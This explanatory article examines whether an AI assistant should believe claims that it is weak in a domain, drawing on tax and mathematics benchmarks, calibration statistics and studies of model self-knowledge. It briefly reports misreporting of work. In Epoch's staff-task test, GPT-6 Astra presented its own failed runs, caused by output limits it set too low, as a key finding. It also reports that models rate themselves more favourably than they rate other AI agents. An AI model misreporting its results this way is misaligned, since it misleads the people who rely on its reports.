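# Should an AI assistant believe claims that it is weaker in some domains than in others?

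## What it means to say that an assistant is weak in a domain

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text and that its developer then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. How well it does this varies by subject. Researchers measure the variation by giving models sets of tasks from a single field, or domain, such as contract law, organic chemistry or Python programming. A model's results on such a set are its domain record. Assistants also encounter claims about their failings in ordinary conversation, without any measurement attached. They can respond by lowering their confidence, checking more, declining to answer, or carrying on as before.

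A user who has been asking an assistant about a tax return might write, "You are bad at tax law. You got three of my questions wrong." The user is reporting three wrong answers and generalizing from them to all of tax law. A reader can't tell from the message how many questions the user asked, whether they all concerned the same deduction, how the user found out that the answers were wrong, or what standard the assistant failed to meet.

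### Weak compared with what

An assistant is weak in a domain if it performs worse there than some standard, and the claim has no definite meaning unless that standard is stated. People commonly compare the assistant's work with its own work in other domains, with other models' work in the same domain, or with the work of human experts. The same assistant can be weak by one of these standards but not by another.

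Whether a model is weak in a domain depends on what it is compared with, as results from Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* show. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, gives each model 193 research questions on US tax, mostly corporate tax, and tools for searching the web and looking up statutes. Tax professionals wrote the questions and, for each one, a reference answer and a list of about 24 things that a good answer must contain. In early September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first of 18 models with 77.64%, under a scoring system that gives partial credit but no credit to an answer that misses an essential point. It looked weak at forms and filings compared with its other tax work, scoring 73.18% there and 87.97% on calculations. It also fell far short of the experts, whose reference answers contain everything on the lists, while its own answers did so on only 49.22%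 of the questions. A user who told it "you are bad at tax forms" would be right if comparing it with the experts or with its own work elsewhere in tax, but wrong if comparing it with other models, since it ranked first on forms as well.

Comparing a model's performance on different tasks is hard because tests differ in difficulty. Nearly every model that Vals AI tested did best on calculations, so some of that gap of almost 15 points comes from differences in how hard the questions are. Raw scores are even more misleading across wider domains. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the same model 55.29% on one test of legal work, Legal Research Bench, and 6.67% on another, Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. These scores differ because the tests involve different tasks and are graded with different strictness.

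Ranking a model against others removes much of this problem, since all of them face the same questions, but the result depends on the choice of test. On Vals AI's *TaxEval*, an older set of tax questions, a different model, Muse Spark 1.2, leads with 80.38%. Models far apart in a ranking can also have similar scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning in which as little as three percentage points separated the top 15 models, so a user would hardly notice that the fifteenth was weaker. Even the top-ranked model can perform poorly. In the same report, the best model at reading analog clocks got 50.1% of them right, compared with 90.1% for people.

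The term "human expert" needs the most care. The professionals behind *Tax Agent Bench* wrote the answers and checks but never took the test themselves, so their perfect score is a standard rather than a measurement of people at work. Measured performance can be much lower. For GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, staff of the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, made undercover visits to 19 randomly selected preparers. Only two calculated the right refund, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *GAO Paid Tax Preparers More Likely to Err Than You* (2014). The sample is far too small to represent the profession, which also varies widely in qualifications. According to GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), some preparers are attorneys or certified public accountants, while most face no testing or education requirement. On DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a test of individual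 tax filing from a research group at Columbia University, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result on 81.8% of returns. The 19 preparers did not work on those returns, so the two figures do not show which is better. But they do make it hard to call an assistant "worse than a human preparer" without specifying which preparer.

Fairer comparisons give people and models the same work. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared essays by eight models and 42 students on the same Thai bar-exam questions. The two best models scored 20 out of 30. The students averaged 12.04 and the best of them scored 21, so even here, whether the best models count as weaker than people depends on whether they are compared with the typical student or the top one. GDPval, a test that Epoch AI describes, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. It has no mark scheme.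 Instead, an expert compares a model's work with a professional's, side by side and unlabelled, and ranks them.

A domain can also be broader than the weakness. DAPLab traced each error on its tax returns to the rule involved and found that Claude Opus 5.5, another strong Anthropic model, made mistakes on the medical and dental deduction at 5.2 times its average rate. If all three of the user's questions concerned medical bills, "you are bad at tax law" would describe a real weakness too broadly.

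### Where the claim comes from

Unlike anyone else who might make the claim, the user saw these particular answers and may know how they turned out, perhaps because an accountant corrected them. But the user may equally have compared them with a mistaken web page. A single user also sees only a tiny part of the assistant's work, and people seldom report the questions that went well.

An operator, meaning a business that builds a product on a model, might include the claim in its standing instructions to the model, for example "You are unreliable on tax; send such questions to an accountant." The operator may be relying on thousands of logged conversations, which would be far better evidence than any one user has, or only on a lawyer's worry about liability. The model usually cannot tell which. It can still refer tax questions to an accountant, since the operator decides what the product is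 for, without taking it as established that it is unreliable on tax.

Developers are in the best position to know where a model is weak, since they can test it in many domains and compare it with its predecessors. But their documentation covers only what they chose to test. Anthropic lists the areas in which it tested Claude Opus 5, including software engineering, mathematical and scientific reasoning, healthcare and "real-world professional work". Tax would have to come under the last of these, and a model can do well on professional work on average and still do badly in one profession. Developers also sell their models, which gives them a reason to say little about failures.

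A claim that a model is weak in a domain may come from the model itself, if someone asks it what it is bad at. Its answer could draw on what it learned in training about systems like itself, and possibly on privileged self-knowledge, which is information that an outside observer with the same data would lack. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed, and any such capacity as narrow and unreliable.

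Much of what a model learned about AI also describes earlier systems. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* reported that "frontier models cannot reliably calculate taxes", with the best one getting fewer than a third of returns right. The finding was sound for the models of the time, but the sentence is undated and in the present tense, so a model that learned it in training could repeat it a year later as a fact about itself. The 81.8% on *TaxLab* comes from a different test, in which models can consult official guidance and question a simulated taxpayer, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure progress. Still, the difference is reason enough to ask which models were tested when reading any such claim.

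### Being right and knowing when

The complaint about tax law concerns accuracy, which is separate from whether the assistant can predict its own accuracy. A model can correctly predict that it will get many tax questions wrong, and a model that gets most of them right may still be unable to predict which answers will be wrong. The usual evidence of this ability is stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model gives in words or numbers. Research papers often call this verbalized confidence.

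Stated confidence can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example that a model should be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Discrimination, which van Duijn and colleagues call by the psychologists' term "sensitivity", is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two assistants give the same ten answers, seven right and three wrong, but attach different confidence to them.

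| Answer | Outcome | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | wrong | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 6 | wrong | 70% | 80% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 8 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 80% |
| 10 | right | 70% | 90% |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated on these answers, because it said 70% ten times and was right seven times. But it has no discrimination, so its user can expect three errors without being able to tell which answers are wrong. Assistant B is poorly calibrated, because all its answers at 90% are right and all its answers at 80% are wrong. Its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so a user who noticed the pattern could accept the answers at 90%, check those at 80% and catch all three mistakes.

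The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. B gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. A's pairs are all ties, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. If B had given 95% to one of its wrong answers, that answer would have outranked all seven right ones, leaving 14 correctly ordered pairs out of 21 and an AUROC of 0.67. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, subtracting 30 points from each of B's figures in the table would leave its AUROC at 1. AUROC therefore cannot show whether a model is overconfident.

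Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. It is zero for A and 17 points for B (87% minus 70%). Michael and colleagues found 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across the models and question sets they tested, an overconfidence of nine points. A model with zero overconfidence can still be poorly calibrated, because being too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones can cancel out in the average.

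The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For A, the seven right answers contribute 0.09 each and the three wrong ones 0.49 each, which gives 0.21. For B, the contributions are 0.01 and 0.64, which gives 0.199. Lower is better, and a model that answered "50%" to everything would get 0.25. The two assistants have nearly the same Brier score but opposite faults, so the score is best read alongside the other measures.

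A model's confidence in its own ability can also depend on whether it is asked before or after it attempts a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) distinguish these two kinds of confidence in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* A claim such as "you are bad at tax law" bears most directly on confidence before the attempt, when the model has little to go on except the kind of question it faces. Afterwards it can inspect its answer, but this may not make its estimate more accurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, models that work through a programming task in many steps, for estimates at both points. On one task, a change to the dark mode of a web browser, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand and named the piece of information it would probably lack. Another agent, built on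 the same model and shown the finished code, found it plausible and gave 82%, but the code failed. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), however, all eight models judged their results more accurately after the task than before it, though still too favourably.

### Believing the claim and acting on it

The truth of the user's claim depends on how the assistant performs against a stated comparison, but whether the assistant should believe it depends on the evidence it has, and good evidence can support a false claim. In the first version of the atlas, Cacioli reported an AUROC of 0.530 for the model GPT-oss-120B, barely better than chance. Anyone who read the paper had reason to believe that the model's confidence figures did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. But the software that collected the replies had failed to find a confidence figure in 980 of 1,500 cases and had filled in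 50 each time. On the 518 usable replies, the AUROC was 0.800. A claim can also be true without good evidence for it. An assistant may be bad at tax law, but three errors out of an unknown number of questions give it too little reason to conclude that it is.

What the assistant should do is a separate question, because action depends on consequences as well as beliefs. Psychologists similarly distinguish monitoring, which is assessing one's own work, from control, which is using that assessment to decide what to do next. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model may have information about the quality of its answer but not reliably act on it. Barkan and colleagues found a problem with monitoring instead. The models they tested made sensible choices given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

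An assistant could accept that it is weaker than a tax attorney and still answer a user who only wants to know which form to download. It could also doubt that it is bad at tax law and still recheck the three answers, because rechecking takes little time, a mistake on a return can bring a penalty, and the answers may be wrong even if the assistant is generally good at tax questions.

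## Checking the claim against evaluation results by domain

An assistant's evaluation results in a domain are usually the best evidence for or against a claim that it is weak there, because they cover many tasks graded by the same standard. For well-known models, independent testers have published results in at least a few domains. Interpreting these results requires some idea of how much models' strengths vary between domains, because if a model that was good at one thing were equally good at everything, almost every claim of a domain weakness would be false.

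### How much strengths differ between domains

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores on dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its late 2025 paper *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how much a single score leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and most were similar in size, so a model that scored high on it generally did better than others at science questions, programming and competition mathematics.

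The next component is the sum that captures the most remaining variation. It was barely larger than random numbers would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the "Claudiness" in the title.

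Epoch AI also compared how models rank on different benchmarks. It sorted 17 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks, and calculated the rank correlation between each pair. This is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two models picked at random will come in the same order on both benchmarks about 80% of the time within a category and about 75% of the time across categories. A poor result on one mathematics test therefore predicts the result on another mathematics test only slightly better than it predicts the result on a coding test.

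These correlations are high partly because some of the benchmarks cover models from many years. Results on one of them run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Differences in size have a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor behind the scores was largely a proxy for model size. Two current models may have different strengths even though large, recent models beat small, old ones at everything. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two models whose ratings by human users were almost identical, 1322 and 1316, but whose results differed substantially across eight types of skill.

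Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores rise together. A single ability might underlie all the tasks, so that improving it improves performance on all of them. Or the skills might be separate, and developers might be working on all of them at once because customers want them all. The group treats Claudiness as slight evidence for separate skills, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the skills are separate, serious weaknesses are most likely in domains that developers have neglected, and testers may well have neglected the same ones. When a model has no results in a domain, it is sensible to start by assuming that it is about as good there as its aggregate score suggests, though this assumption is less certain for more unusual domains.

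### A documented weakness: Claude and mathematics

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reports that for several generations, Claude models had done better on software engineering benchmarks than their general scores would predict, and worse on mathematics. The gap in mathematics seemed to be narrowing. It was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and larger for earlier models.

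Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains what these points are. The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how widely the difficulty of its questions varies. It then predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. To calculate a mathematics score, Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the full index and finds the capability that best fits the model's results on the mathematics benchmarks alone. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of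 155 should score 62%, and one with a capability of 160 should score 73%.

The index judges difficulty by how AI models perform, so Claude's weakness in mathematics was relative to other models. A Claude model with a large gap could still have been much better at mathematics than most of its users. The gap also understates the contrast between mathematics and everything else, because the mathematics benchmarks count towards the general score, and poor results on them lower that score too. But Epoch calculates a domain score from as few as two benchmarks, so it publishes 90% intervals, and a one-point difference is too small to take seriously without checking them.

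Lee's later *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering, so Claude had kept its relative strength there. The claim that Astra was weak at software engineering would have been true relative to its own mathematics score or to Fable 5.1. But Astra's software engineering score was as high as Fable 5.1's overall score, which was the second highest of any model.

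### How chance produces a weakest domain

Some apparent weaknesses in domain scores are only noise. Suppose an assistant has the same true accuracy, 85%, in every domain, and a tester gives it 250 questions in each. The standard error of one domain's score, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 250), or about 2.3 percentage points. The difference between two domains' scores contains the errors of both, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 3.2 points. About 95% of measured differences would fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero, or ±6.3 points. An assistant that scored 87% in contract law and 82% in organic chemistry, a difference of 5 points, might therefore be equally good at both.

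That calculation assumes that the tester chose the two domains in advance. In practice people scan a list of results and pick the lowest. If the assistant is equally good in 20 domains, chance alone will put the lowest score about 4 points below the mean on average, and the highest and lowest scores more than 8 points apart. So the best and worst domains will usually differ by more than ±6.3 points, a reasonable margin for a single planned comparison.

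| Questions per domain | 95% interval on the difference between two domains | Average shortfall of the lowest of 20 equal domains |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14.0 points | 9.4 points |
| 250 | ±6.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 2,500 | ±2.0 points | 1.3 points |

Many tests of realistic work are much smaller than this, because the tasks are expensive to write and mark. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 domains, or about 19 per domain. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it "bad at software engineering". The tasks are also very hard. When the benchmark launched a few weeks earlier, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model scored 12%.

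Suppose that every domain has 19 pass-or-fail tasks and that a model has a 12% chance of passing each one. It will fail all 19 tasks in a given domain about 9% of the time, and the chance that it scores zero in at least one of the 11 domains is about 64%. Even a zero in software engineering would then be weak evidence of a domain weakness. The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker at software engineering than overall is more believable than this suggests, because Lee's separate figures show the same weakness in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

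A second test on new questions is the best protection against such errors. If the low score was bad luck, the next one will probably be close to the average. If another test isn't possible, an analyst can move the lowest score partway towards the mean, a correction called shrinkage.

### Why the name of a domain predicts so little

Even an accurately measured domain average can be a poor guide to the next task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested how far success carries over between tasks on the same subject. They collected 31 tables of data from fields such as medicine, finance and transport. Each row describes one case, such as a patient or a flight, and each column holds one fact about it. They hid one column at a time and asked models to predict it from the others, which gave them 316 tasks. The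 tasks were "zero-shot", meaning that the models saw no solved examples.

The measure, AUC, is the same statistic as AUROC, applied here to the model's predictions instead of its confidence. Many of the tables contained some columns that GPT-4o mini predicted very well, with an AUC above 0.9, and others on which it did worse than chance. Differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variance in its scores, and differences between tasks on the same table accounted for the other 81%. For a small Llama model, differences between tables accounted for even less, 12.8%.

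Some columns are hard for anyone to predict. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues divided each score by that of XGBoost, a standard prediction program that they had trained on the real answers. The table then accounted for 53% of the variance for GPT-4o mini and 48% for Llama. So the models were better at some subjects than at others, after adjusting for task difficulty. But users face tasks at their actual difficulty, so the 19% is the relevant figure for them. A model's results on other columns of a table were a weak guide to its result on the column of interest, and another model's result on the same task was a better one.

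The models were small or are now old, and predicting a column in a table differs from answering a legal question, so the exact percentages may not apply to today's assistants. The general point probably does, because tasks on the same subject often require different skills. Maimon and colleagues gave 60 models 44 tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same models tended to do well. A test on legal contracts fell into the same group as one that asks whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing. A mathematics test fell into the same group as a test of judging how faithful a summary is, apparently because both require exactness. An assistant that does poorly on that mathematics test might therefore be just as careless with the figures in a summary, even though summarizing isn't usually considered mathematics.

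A complaint about a particular kind of task is therefore easier to check, and more useful if true, than a complaint about a whole field. If a user says "You keep applying last year's thresholds," the assistant can check the thresholds in its next answer, whereas "You are bad at tax law" covers hundreds of tasks, many of which the assistant may do well.

### When benchmark scores mislead

A system's evaluation results in a domain can also misrepresent its ability there. Social scientists use the term construct validity for whether a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Kearns applies the idea to benchmarks and points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, for example well enough to file their taxes, rather than how it does on any particular mathematics test.

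Contamination is a common reason why a model's benchmark scores don't match its ability. If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, the model can score well by repeating memorized answers. This is more likely with public tests that have been online for years than with new, private ones, so a model can appear weak in a domain only because that domain has the newest test. Developers can also train their models with certain benchmarks in mind, which Epoch AI suspects is more common among models whose weights anyone can download. Paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem also shifted scores drastically in several studies that Kearns cites.

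Faulty answer keys make models look worse than they are. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. In 2026 an audit corrected errors in 42% of the problems (backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). Scores rose for all models, while their rankings stayed broadly similar. The old version had therefore understated how good the models were at mathematics, though it had ranked them fairly well.

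Benchmarks also stop being informative when models become too good for them, which researchers call saturation. In Epoch's formula, capabilities of 155 and 160 predicted scores 11 points apart on the benchmark with a difficulty of 150. With a difficulty of 110 and the same slope, both predictions are about 99% and less than half a point apart, so noise would hide a real weakness. Very hard tests have the same problem because all models score near zero. Test designers cannot easily avoid this, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. A test with questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences only between models near that level. A test with questions of every difficulty covers more models, but it has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

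A larger problem is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to specify and mark. Epoch AI therefore began testing models on work its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marking the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. The staff would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

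In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November. All six also fell short of the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. A model can therefore lead on the aggregate score and still produce work an employer would not accept.

This is one organization's work on a limited number of tasks, and its standard may be stricter than many employers'. But the results help explain why models look better on benchmarks than in practice. According to Hong and colleagues, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found that even three benchmarks designed to represent paid work consist of well-defined and relatively self-contained tasks. A high benchmark score in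 a domain is therefore weak evidence against a user's complaint about open-ended work there. A low score is stronger evidence for the complaint, if the test was sound and large enough, because a model that struggles with the well-defined version of a task is unlikely to do better on the open-ended version.

### How quickly a true claim expires

In late 2025, the analysis of Claudiness linked Claude models to weak performance on FrontierMath's fourth and hardest tier. By May 2026, the gap between Claude's mathematics score and its general score had almost closed. In June, Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, led the rankings on the corrected version of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The claim that Claude is behind in mathematics was a fair summary in late 2025 but was false about seven months later, at least on this benchmark.

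The opposite claim lasted about three. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on the hardest tier as 98%. Vellum, a software company that reproduced OpenAI's comparison, lists 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Fable was again behind the leader in mathematics, but a user who concluded that it was bad at the subject would have been very wrong. All these scores are from the corrected version. Comparing them with scores from 2025 would exaggerate the models' progress, because part of the rise came from fixing the problems.

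GPT-5, released in August 2025, is set at 150 on the index by definition, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 about 13 months later, so the frontier rose by roughly 1.2 points a month. At that rate, a model four points behind the leaders in some domain is a little over three months behind them, and its successor may well arrive sooner than that.

Claims about whole kinds of work have become outdated just as fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, at least as well as a paid professional. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of them. By July 2026, the newest models completed substantially more of the projects than their predecessors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November Anthropic reported a score of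 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's staff had to drop a basic chart-making task from their own test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

These claims go out of date because users say "Claude" or "ChatGPT", and the model behind those names changes every few months. Claude Opus 4 itself is as good or bad at mathematics as it was when Epoch tested it, so a statement about it that includes the date remains true. A comparison with other models can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because a model that was once average in a domain becomes relatively weak as its competitors improve.

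An assistant rarely learns its own evaluation results by domain during training, because testers usually publish them after training ends. To check a claim against those results, it generally has to look them up or get them from its developer or operator.

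## Asking the model where it is weak

An assistant seldom has access to its own evaluation results, so a user might ask it what it is bad at. The answer takes seconds and can cover domains that nobody has tested. But it is useful only if it adds information to the model's record in that domain or, where the model has no record, to the records of similar models. To add any, the assistant needs privileged self-knowledge, or at least the ability to guess better than the user could from published results.

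An encouraging early paper, Anthropic's *Language models (mostly) know what they know* (2022), reported that large models could estimate fairly well how likely a proposed answer was to be right. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before proposing one. This skill partly carried over to new kinds of task, but their predictions were poorly calibrated there, so a model's account of its weaknesses may be less reliable in unfamiliar domains.

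Binder and colleagues (2025) gave models extra training on records of their own behavior and found that each could then predict its own choices better than other models could. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues note in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that this advantage often appeared only in simple settings and did not consistently extend to unfamiliar tasks. Recent models still make plain mistakes in predicting their own behavior. In one example from Zeng, Assis and Wang's *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading sentence added to an arithmetic problem would not change their answer. It changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten.

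### Whether a self-report is about the model

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's description of itself is really about that model. Their nine evaluations covered accuracy on exam questions, giving in to a user who pushes back, lying under pressure, breaking company rules and other behavior. The 12 entries were six small and medium-sized models, plus three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that were each run with and without step-by-step reasoning.

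Each evaluation has several conditions, such as exam subjects, and each model has a measured rate in each, such as its accuracy in that subject. Blandfort and Pawar asked the models to predict these rates, then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 0 again means no relationship.

They also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model's self-reports drew on information specific to that model, they should predict its behavior better than its answers about AI agents in general do, but they did not. When the models saw only a description of each situation, their self-reports had an average correlation of +0.04 with their behavior, compared with +0.16 for their answers about AI agents in general. When they could see the exact test questions, the correlations were +0.24 and +0.28, a difference well within chance. The models'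 predictions about themselves also fitted other models' behavior (+0.25) almost as well as their own (+0.27).

The capability evaluation relates most closely to domain weakness. It measures accuracy on 20 questions in each of 57 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The final scores come from 23 subjects that Blandfort and Pawar had held back.

| Basis for predicting a model's accuracy by subject | Correlation with measured accuracy |
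|---|---|
| Its self-report, from a description of the subject | +0.06 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.10 |
| Its prediction about itself after seeing the questions | +0.43 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general after seeing the questions | +0.40 |
| Other models' average predictions about themselves after seeing the questions | +0.62 |
| Other models' average measured results | +0.83 |

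A self-report with a correlation of +0.06 is almost useless for finding a model's weak subjects. Seeing the questions helped a lot, but it helped nearly as much when the model was predicting for AI agents in general, so most of the gain came from reading the questions rather than from self-knowledge. Other models' measured results were by far the best guide, and using them didn't require asking the model anything. Part of the lead in the last two rows probably comes from averaging, which cancels out the oddities of individual models, but anyone with access to published results can average them too.

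Models were no better than an outside model at interpreting their own records. Blandfort and Pawar showed each model its measured rates in some conditions and asked it to predict the rest. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same information, made better predictions, with an average correlation of +0.28, against +0.19 for the models predicting their own rates. On the capability evaluation, the correlations were +0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for the models themselves.

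Naming the model did make its answers more favorable. Where a high rate meant harmful behavior, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the capability evaluation, they predicted higher accuracy for themselves. The leading models' self-reports were not detectably better than the small models', though the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

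### How much there was to know

These results do not show that models lack self-knowledge of their academic subjects, because there was hardly any to be had. If every model finds the same subjects hard, a model that knows its own weaknesses perfectly knows nothing that the other models' results wouldn't reveal. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the variation as

1 − (r / c)²,

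where r is the correlation between a model's results and other models' average results, and c is the highest correlation that any prediction could reach given the noise in the measurements. With only 20 questions per subject, a single lucky guess moves a score by five points, so c is well below 1.

On the capability evaluation, the share is about 0.04, so r is about 98% of c. Since r is 0.83, c is about 0.85. A model with perfect knowledge of its own accuracy in every subject could therefore raise the correlation by only about 0.02. The self-reports still failed, at +0.06, but mostly by missing what is true of all models. The models could have done much better just by naming the subjects that AI systems find hard.

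The estimate also depends on which models are compared, and it covers only the pattern across subjects. A model that scored 20 points below the others in every subject would have the same pattern and a share of zero, despite being much weaker. MMLU may also understate how much models differ, since all its subjects use the same kind of multiple-choice question. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering differ by several points for a single model.

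Self-reports were no better where models did differ. In one evaluation, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent and a customer presses it to break company policy. The model-specific share was about 0.97, and neither other models' results (−0.09) nor the model's own self-reports (+0.01) were a useful guide to how it would behave. This is better evidence that models lack self-knowledge than the exam result, though it rests on only seven conditions per model and concerns behavior rather than ability.

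### Choosing the harder of two kinds of task

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked models more directly about their weaknesses in particular domains. They tested 27 open and six proprietary models that answer questions about images. Before the test, they described one kind of task at a time, such as counting objects or reading text, showed the model two examples, and asked how many of 100 such questions it would get right.

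GLM-4.6V-Flash, a typical open model, predicted that it would score 80% on judging spatial relations and 82% on visual mathematics. It scored 88% and 52%. Across the open models, the predictions correctly identified the harder of two kinds of task in 52% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The other models' average accuracy identified the harder kind in 94%. When Kim and Moon asked the models which of two kinds they would do better on, only 42% of the choices were correct.

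Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model whose predictions beat the other models' average, by 85% to 70%, but it fell to 49% when asked to choose directly. An assistant can predict its average accuracy well and still misjudge where it is weak. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% accuracy overall and scored 87%, but it predicted its lowest score on finding small details in large images, which was one of its best tasks, at 94%.

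Kim and Moon also checked whether the predictions matched each model's particular strengths and weaknesses, after removing what the other models' results explained. The remaining correlation averaged +0.12, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.28. The predictions may reflect a little self-knowledge, but too little to rely on when deciding which tasks to delegate.

### A shared scale of difficulty

An assistant that can't rank whole domains might still recognize particular questions that it can't answer but other models can. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models for this ability in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, using six benchmarks of factual recall, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model whether it could answer each question, yes or no, and then checked whether it did.

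On the factual questions, the models mostly agreed on which questions looked hard, so their answers largely followed a single scale of difficulty. They differed in how hard a question had to look before they said no. A cautious model, for instance, said no to the hardest-looking half, and a bold one only to the hardest-looking tenth. On the factual recall test, the scale's correlation with a similar scale of actual performance was 0.59 over all questions, but only 0.23 on the questions that mattered most, those where models differed noticeably in both confidence and results.

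Moran and Whiting then compared the models two at a time, using a measure they call pairwise calibration. Suppose Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't. If such predictions tend to be right, Claude should do better than Gemini on these questions more often than it does worse. The measure is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 if the two match perfectly. The average was 0.037 for factual recall and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics.

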